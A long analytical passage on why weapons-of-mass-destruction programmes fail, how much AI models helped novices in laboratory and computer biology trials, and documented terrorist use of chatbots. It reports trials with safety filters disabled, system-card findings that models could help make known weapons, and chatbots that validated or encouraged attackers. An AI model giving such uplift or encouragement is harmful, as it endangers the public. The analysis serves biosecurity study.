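South Korea and Taiwan fit neither account well. Both worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under American pressure. They had a motive and growing technical ability, but continuing would have endangered their alliances with the United States. Counting them as countries that did not want the bomb would hide how much the risk to those alliances mattered.

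### Why rulers undermined their own programmes

Kemp's results are hard to reconcile with how often nuclear weapons projects fail. Hymans writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, even though nuclear equipment and knowledge had spread around the world. Those that succeeded generally took far longer than expected. Hymans objects to what he calls "proliferation determinism", the belief that the bomb is now fairly easy to get, so more nuclear states are inevitable.

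He blames politics, arguing that scientists and engineers work best when they can follow professional standards, which includes telling their superiors about problems. Many rulers of developing countries destroy that professionalism by interfering with the work, and so obstruct a project they badly want to succeed.

A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes two of Hymans's cases. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Yugoslav leader Tito ordered his generals to produce one too, but they never did. In China, Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb, but his organiser, Nie Rongzhen, was free to run the project and achieved a test after about five years. The reviewer accepts that good management matters but regards Hymans's general theory as a much more ambitious claim. China also had Soviet help in the project's early years and many more people to draw on than Yugoslavia, so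 the comparison cannot isolate the effect of management.

The Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes offer further support. Lynn Eden's introduction to the reviews in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) summarises Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on them. Scientists and officials who feared Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi gave them unrealistic timetables and progress reports. Aum's project leaders did much the same with Asahara.

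Kemp and Hymans can both be right. A small, competent team may be able to build centrifuges, but many of the rulers who want nuclear weapons interfere with such teams. In his contribution to the roundtable, Hymans argues that the states and terrorist groups that most want weapons of mass destruction are the least likely to succeed, because they routinely violate the norms of scientific work. Amodei similarly suggests that ability and destructive motive are negatively correlated, but Hymans attributes the pattern to how an organisation treats its experts, whatever their personalities.

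### Tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that knowledge was a greater barrier to biological weapons programmes than materials or equipment. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons workers, from technicians to managers. Her book examines the "intangible" obstacles to such weapons, meaning skills, organisation and management.

Much of this knowledge is tacit. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy. They have learned to recognise this through long practice but can't easily explain it to a beginner, and some don't realise how much they know. Written instructions leave such things out because the people writing them can't describe them or don't think to, so a reader can follow every step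 and still fail without knowing why.

Three features make tacit knowledge hard to acquire quickly. It is specific, so experience with one organism may be little help with another, and a programme that changes course after a failure may have to start learning again. It is also spread across a team, with no member understanding the whole project. And it fades when people stop using it. Eden and colleagues report that in the 2000s the United States had trouble reproducing a foam for its Trident missile warheads because the specialists who knew how to make it had retired.

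She reports long learning times. The staff at Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s, included leading virologists, but they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists experienced in it. American veterans told her that their programme had needed about two decades. She also cites research suggesting that a civilian physicist takes five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist. These figures come largely from people's memories of big government programmes with demanding standards, so they are not the minimum for every kind of weapon.

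Secrecy slows learning. A covert programme keeps its teams apart, so one team's discovery may never reach another that needs it, and problems go unnoticed for longer. Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same effects in small state programmes and in Aum, and argues that they are worse for anyone who has to hide.

Experts can underestimate all this. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet bioweapons scientist whether terrorists could make a weapon of that kind, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him how they would do it. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. American veterans reacted the same way, she told Hear This Idea.

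In her essay for Bertherat and colleagues, she applies the argument to AI. She writes that language models make information easier to find but don't supply the skills that written sources leave out, and that new tools create new problems that only an expert can recognise and solve. This is a prediction based on history, and laboratory trials of AI can test it.

Other scholars accept most of her history but question parts of the explanation. Hymans complains in the roundtable that her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, never defines success, so readers can't tell how much the barriers would prevent. He also asks how the Soviet Union achieved anything if its programme was as badly organised as she says. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may have helped it by letting scientists escape interference from Moscow, whereas Iraq's much smaller staff could not escape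 Saddam's.

### How well money predicted results

In the book she also estimates what four governments spent on biological weapons.

| Programme | Duration | Estimated spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Iraq | About 20 years | More than $80 million in the last five years alone | Large stocks of agents, but ineffective weapons |
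| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | A wider range of weapons, though work on engineered pathogens remained exploratory |

Programmes that spent more achieved more, but not in proportion to their budgets. Aum spent about $10 million on its biological work and produced nothing that worked. The Soviet Union spent 50 times as much as the United States, and nothing suggests that its programme was 50 times as effective. Iraq spent about $16 million a year in the last five years of its programme, compared with an American average of about $26 million. The real gap was wider, because most of the American money was spent earlier, when a dollar bought more. Iraq still had a substantial budget, yet it ended up with weapons that would hardly have worked.

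Four cases are too few to separate the effect of money from the effects of everything that came with it. The two superpowers also had far more scientists and a longer time to learn. In Iraq, the leadership meddled in technical decisions, and for years the programme lacked specialists for important stages of the work. According to the essay in Bertherat and colleagues, Iraq had bought production equipment but could not use it at scale until an expert joined in the late 1980s.

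Ouagrham-Gormley treats South Africa's programme as a failure, but Hymans points out that its main task was to supply assassination weapons, which death squads linked to the apartheid government then used extensively. By that standard, South Africa's programme, the cheapest of the four, may have been the most successful. Spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a programme will achieve a modest aim, although no programme in the table got a weapon of mass destruction cheaply.

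### Why nuclear terrorism depends on a state

Ouagrham-Gormley said on the Hear This Idea podcast that nuclear weapons have two barriers, material and expertise, while biological weapons have only expertise. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither exists in nature in a usable form or quantity. Producing them takes expensive, specialised plants that outsiders have a good chance of noticing. Biological work uses equipment with many legitimate purposes, so controls on materials are less effective.

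A state with enough time can build its own enrichment plant, and Kemp found that many states had learned to do so. A terrorist group would have to run a plant for years without losing control of the site or attracting an attack, and no group has come close. A group could therefore realistically get fissile material only from a government that had already made it, if that government handed it over, failed to guard it or collapsed.

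A government is unlikely to give terrorists a nuclear weapon deliberately, because it would lose control of the weapon and could face retaliation if investigators traced it. Security lapses and state collapse are harder to deter, since nobody has to decide to help the terrorists. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, security weakened at many of its nuclear sites, and police in several countries later seized small amounts of weapons-usable material. The United States paid to improve protection at the sites. Terrorists are not known to have obtained enough material for a bomb.

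The nuclear barrier therefore depends unusually little on how clever or determined the terrorists are. Better knowledge would help a group that already had the material, but would not supply it. The barrier depends on how well a few dozen governments guard their material, and it could weaken suddenly if one of those governments collapsed.

### What carries over to small groups

Small groups need tacit knowledge as much as states do, but they have fewer people to acquire it and less time before someone discovers them. Secrecy also hurts them more. If Vector's virologists needed five years with expert teachers, a few amateurs without teachers should find the same work much harder. In 2016 Hymans called the idea of a lone terrorist making a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement a "Hollywood fantasy".

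Hymans also gives a reason why the history of state programmes may be too reassuring. Armies want weapons that hit a chosen target, work predictably and spare their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of these qualities, so a military programme's failure does not prove that it could not have killed many people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet the Soviet Union was still struggling to perfect its battlefield weapons years later. The example supports his point about military standards, but the leak came from a large state plant with trained staff, and no small group has had such a plant.

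Of the lessons from state programmes, those about motives apply least well to non-state actors. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue in Bertherat and colleagues that it may be impossible to deny a rich state the capability for biological weapons, so policy should make governments less willing to pursue them. For non-state actors they recommend focusing on denying capability, because some want a catastrophe and few have a state's resources. They quote an estimate that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. Only three of the groups in Kallenborn and Ackerman's typology did more than talk, or one for every thousand on that estimate. The two lists use different definitions, but the gap suggests that groups that believe in an apocalypse seldom try to cause one.

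Threats of punishment work best against governments, which have territory and a population to lose and usually want to survive. A terrorist cell whose members expect to die has much less to lose, and investigators may never identify it. Such threats still have some effect on groups that hold land or depend on public support, as Islamic State and al-Qaeda did.

States have a further reason for restraint with diseases that spread from person to person. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in the same collection that pathogens capable of causing a pandemic are useless as weapons, because no attacker could control where they spread. This should persuade a government that cares about its own population, but it would not deter someone with omnicidal intent, who would want the disease to spread everywhere.

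Governments can also try to convince attackers that they would fail. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that boasting about defences against disease would work, since the COVID-19 pandemic exposed how weak they are. She would rather publicise how difficult the weapons are to make. That might have discouraged Zawahiri, who took an interest in them after hearing that they were easy to make. Alexander Montgomery, another contributor to the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, suggests that it may be better to let would-be attackers waste their time, because their efforts would also give warning of their intentions. This warning depends on somebody noticing the efforts, and many of the state programmes Carus studied escaped notice until they were over.

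## Trials of whether AI helps people plan and do laboratory work

Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply practical skill. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of people the same work and letting only one group use AI.

### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than similar people achieve without it. To measure it, researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keener or more capable ones might pick AI, and their success would make it look more helpful than it was. With random assignment, any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap in results chance alone would produce.

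The comparison group gets the internet because an attacker would have it anyway. If 10 per cent of that group and 15 per cent of the AI group complete a task, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. If 15 per cent of both groups complete it, there is no uplift, even if people found the AI helpful.

In a careful trial, the graders also don't know which group produced which work, and the researchers register their main measure in advance so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

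Until recently, hardly any AI developers ran such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan and did no laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn laboratory work by themselves. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so many already knew some biology.

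An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and nobody in either group could ask another person for help.

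The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them made up the core workflow: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot copy itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three.

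Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
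| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 63 per cent of the other group, which was a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable, because people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

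The AI group seems to have lost its lead at DNA assembly. Based on the percentages, about 14 people in that group produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group. But only four of the 14 also completed the DNA assembly, compared with five of the nine.

### Why nine completions settle so little

If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's. Hong and colleagues calculated that the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

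The researchers sized the trial assuming that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, and a panel of experts and forecasters had also expected higher rates. The researchers estimate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86 per cent. Their estimate for the core workflow was 1.32, even though fewer people in the AI group finished it, because the model also uses results from tasks that more people completed.

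The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. It also assumes that results on one task are informative about another, which is doubtful if AI helped with cells but not with DNA. Still, other evidence suggests that AI helped. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect is unlikely.

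The trial tested only knowledge and hands-on skill. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to work in secret or deliver anything to a victim. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, so even the nine who finished had not shown that they could make a virus unaided. But a determined attacker might work harder than a paid student and for longer than eight weeks, and could ask other people for help.

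### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced results more favorable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without.

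Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the internet group, but it describes only one more person in that group succeeding, which would make two.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. While designing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but users complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people rather than on statistical significance, because people vary too much and the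 groups will usually be small. That is sensible for a trial of ten people, but policymakers will still need larger trials to learn how much AI raises the success rate.

### Much larger gains on a computer

AI helped far more when the work involved no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

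That figure is a ratio of two odds, each being the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This is still a very large gain, though novices with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

The questions were also hard for specialists. On a test of practical virology, experts without AI scored 22 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for novices with AI and 5 per cent for novices without it. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. On most tests, the best AI model alone did better than the novices using AI.

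AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task. Novices without AI scored 58 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for those with it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper they needed, and suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only tentative.

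These findings come from a small group of people. Ten people without a scientific background answered nearly all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI over two months, and the other 47 did the coding tasks. Hundreds of answers from ten people give less information about novices in general than the same number from hundreds of people would.

### Why tests and laboratories give different answers

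The two trials used models of about the same age. AI more than tripled the share of correct answers on the computer tasks but had no clear effect on the share of people who completed three laboratory tasks in a row. The different measures may explain part of this contrast, but several features of laboratory work could also make AI less useful there.

Written tests usually give the model a complete, well-phrased question. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the answer, and may lack the knowledge to do any of these. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI who said they were 100 per cent confident were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Such errors matter more in a laboratory than on a test because they can ruin days of work.

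Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants may also have used the AI poorly, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to it. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so poor use may not explain much.

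These findings fit the idea that tacit knowledge is the barrier, but the results for individual tasks fit it less well. Cell culture depends heavily on practised technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, a skill that Ouagrham-Gormley used as an example. Yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI did not visibly help with DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty comes before the lab work starts.

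*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains part of this by reanalysing the trial using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the other 44.

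The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used pieces and a method in their final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI had frequently given incorrect advice.

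The 41 per cent figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their laboratory work. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the argument that the need for tacit knowledge will protect the public however good AI becomes, since better models can correct bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. But they tested only the advice, not whether people who receive better advice succeed in the laboratory.

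Professional scientists also seem to get less from AI in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with experiments. Developers are trying to make written tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Such tests still can't show whether a person will carry out the AI's advice correctly.

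### Biologists with doctorates, and newer models

AI companies have released many models since the Active Site trial. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial's co-author Luca Righetti wrote that four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted. A company would rely on the written tests between trials, and tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed a problem. As Righetti acknowledges, this doesn't work for a release the developer can't reverse, which would include any model people can download and run themselves.

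The trials Anthropic has published on its 2026 models test only written plans. The April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes two of them. The participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence. In the first trial, they had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

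Six people had only the internet, ten had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the internet group, but its procedures averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The best procedure had two critical failures, and nobody wrote a complete one. Five attempts by the model alone averaged 4.0 critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would regard an average below 1.8 as notable.

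The groups were small, and progress between models was uneven. In an earlier trial, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, perhaps because they could spread the work over four days instead of three. As Anthropic itself says, there is a large gap between writing a procedure, even one that scores perfectly, and carrying it out.

In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. Expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. An attacker who relies on such a model could waste months on a bad plan.

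Anthropic has become less reassuring about its later models. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model adds that several of its predecessor's weaknesses remained. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, based on a range of tests, not measurements of how often people succeed in a laboratory.

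*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on the most recent exercise, which used Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants worked on one of two scenarios. In one, 13 of 16 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

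People's opinions of how much AI helped them are a poor substitute for a comparison group. During the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. The graders' estimates are better evidence, and they suggest that AI saved people a lot of time on plans that still would not work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed a dangerous threshold, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that does.

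### Whether to study novices or experts

Critics of the Active Site trial say it studied the wrong people by testing novices. They argue that experts should benefit from a better model long before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If governments and companies wait for novices to succeed before acting, they may act years too late. As examples of trained attackers, the critics can point to Aum's scientists and the main suspect in the anthrax letters.

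The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. The United States has more than 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. If one person in a million in each group wanted to kill millions, there would be 300 such novices and 0.2 such experts. Suppose, using invented success rates, that AI raised an expert's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent and a novice's from zero to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.002 among the experts and by 0.03 among the novices, 15 times as much.

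No feasible trial could detect a success rate of 1 in 10,000, because a group of 77 would almost certainly contain no successes. A trial in which novices do poorly therefore can't rule out the danger that one of many novices would succeed. But the reply holds only if a novice's chance rises above zero, and a novice who lacks materials or a laboratory may have no chance even with perfect advice. It also depends on all 300 novices making a serious attempt.

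AI may mainly help experts work faster. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe Mythos Preview, and they typically concluded that it saved an expert meaningful time. Specialists could already construct largely feasible scenarios, so they are not held back by a lack of knowledge. Several said the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, although one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field.

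If that is right, the people to study next are those between novices and virologists, such as someone with a science degree who can work in a laboratory but lacks one or two specialised skills. They outnumber virologists and are better than novices at catching bad advice. The trials so far provide little evidence about them. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

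Trials with trained people are harder to run. Righetti points out that experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and such work needs closer oversight. Experts also vary so much that two small groups may be unequal from the start. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare that person's two results. Zhang and colleagues did something like this with their ten non-scientists, and the design would suit laboratory work as long as the first task didn't teach people how to do the second.

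## Recorded use of AI by violent and criminal actors

The volunteers in uplift trials meant no harm, so evidence about people who intend harm comes from court papers, police statements and AI developers' reports on the misuse of their models. These sources include no comparison group, so in each case we have to judge what the attacker would probably have done without AI.

The number of known cases is growing. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in October 2026, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, which also includes mass violence with no political motive, found more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with operations, linked to more than 70 deaths (reposted by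 the German crime-prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026). That is a little over two deaths per case, close to the average for all terrorist attacks in 2025.

Many attackers would have used AI even if it did not help their attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of governments, at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population uses AI. If attackers in those countries are like everyone else, more than half of them use AI for something, so finding a chat log on an attacker's phone is no more surprising than finding a search history.

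Eleven plots is a low number. At the rate rich countries recorded in the 2010s, the roughly 1.1 billion people of Europe and North America would have seen about 600 terrorist attacks in the 22 months ICCT covers, and eleven is about 2 per cent of that. Perhaps few attackers use AI for planning, but more likely the public seldom hears about it. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) notes that security agencies often don't disclose how attackers used AI.

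### What AI did in individual attacks

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan*, 2025). The sheriff called this a "game-changer", while OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had supplied only information already public (Catalini, *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, 2025).

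OpenAI has an interest in that answer, but Livelsberger probably did not need the help. He had deployed twice to Afghanistan and had far more relevant training than most attackers. Fortune (2025) reported that the sheriff thought he had probably planned a more damaging attack and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. If so, AI did not help him avoid a basic practical problem. He left notes calling the explosion a "wake up call" for the country, which suggests he wanted attention more than mass death.

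The Palm Springs bombing is more relevant to serious destructive intent. On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. The US Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* says that records from an AI chat application show he had researched explosives. But prosecutors also alleged that a man who shared his beliefs had supplied large amounts of material and stayed with him for two weeks while they experimented together. On that account, a human accomplice overcame the main obstacle, which was getting materials, and the AI supplied the kind of information that bombers had found without it for decades. The alleged accomplice died in custody that June, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, a copy of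 a Wikipedia article, so no trial will test the allegations against him.

Prosecutors describe Bartkus's motive as a belief that non-existence is best. This is close to strong negative utilitarianism, which Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any violent group or individual as of 2023. Bartkus attacked a fertility clinic, though we might expect someone with that belief to want everyone dead. He may have chosen the clinic as a symbol, or this may have been the most destructive attack he thought he could carry out. Prosecutors mention no attempt to get a more destructive weapon, so we can't tell which from this case.

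Several other cases involve weapons that need little skill:

- Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida's attorney general says ChatGPT gave him "significant advice" and has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Gold (2026), in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*. Ikner pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI denies responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported.
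- A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates in May 2025 after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW.
- A Massachusetts teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had used ChatGPT for stories about killing his family, prosecutors told a court in August 2026, as reported by Tsui and Riess (2026), in *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT to create*. The court entered a plea of not guilty.

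People carried out shootings and stabbings long before chatbots were widely used, so lack of knowledge evidently did not hold most others back. If AI mattered in these cases, it probably affected the attackers' motives. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth, had discussed his plan with a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend. A chatbot that encourages such a person could raise the rate of attempts without making anyone more capable. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists, but that it can speed up someone's path to violence by validating what they already believe.

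A group carried out the deadliest of these attacks, a car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi that killed 11 people in November 2025. Indian investigators allege that one member of the cell used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosive devices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*. It isn't clear that his research contributed to the car bomb. The cell could probably have built a bomb without ChatGPT, because it had plenty of human help. Investigators, who link the cell to an offshoot of al-Qaeda, had charged 13 people by June 2026, including a paediatrician they call a founding member, according to ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets three more in Red Fort blast case* (2026).

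### An insurgent group with its own AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organisation comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Both of the group's main factions had set up units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. The factions used AI before, during and after operations, for help with weapons and tactics and to review what had gone wrong. Jihadists from abroad trained selected commanders to use it, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

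Former members described practical gains, including better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, and she does not argue that it enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Boko Haram had been bombing and raiding for more than a decade before chatbots existed. The gains are also hard to attribute to AI, because the group acquired foreign instructors, laptops and years of combat experience over the same period.

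Some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's recorded use of AI has stayed conventional. This may be because the leaders do not want such weapons, or because they do not believe AI would get them any. The same uncertainty applies to Islamic State, which used crude chemicals to supplement guns and bombs.

Experts disagree about how much these uses of AI matter. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that in the public cases known at the time, generative AI had not provided capabilities that would have been difficult to get by other means. Dass told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make attacks more numerous or more successful. But he thinks some lone actors have begun asking chatbots for the support that Islamic State's remote coaches once gave. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism,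 concedes that a determined person can find most of the information without AI, but he argues that a "bomb-making coach" is much more useful than a manual.

Hadley's argument is plausible for people who would get stuck and give up. But they are hard to identify in the record, because an attacker who needed a coach looks much the same afterwards as one who merely used one. Kempkey and colleagues treat documented AI-assisted plots as part of the evidence that AI planning will raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. The plots are good evidence that attackers have adopted AI but weaker evidence for either effect, because nobody knows how many plotters would have tried, or failed, without it.

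### What criminals did once hacking tools were cheap

Cybercrime is a useful comparison because capable tools for it have been cheap for years. Criminals can rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, without knowing how to write it. If many people wanted destruction for its own sake and lacked only the means, these tools should have made purely destructive attacks common.

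Most recorded cyberattacks are carried out for money. In its 2023 review of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon attributed about 95 per cent to financial motives. That figure somewhat overstates the pattern, because Verizon counts only incidents in which someone gains access to data, and so leaves out attacks that only wipe a computer. The criminals whose ransomware led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021 said they had wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks, but researchers have still not confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. The American and British governments attributed the costliest destructive attack, NotPetya in 2017, to Russian military intelligence.

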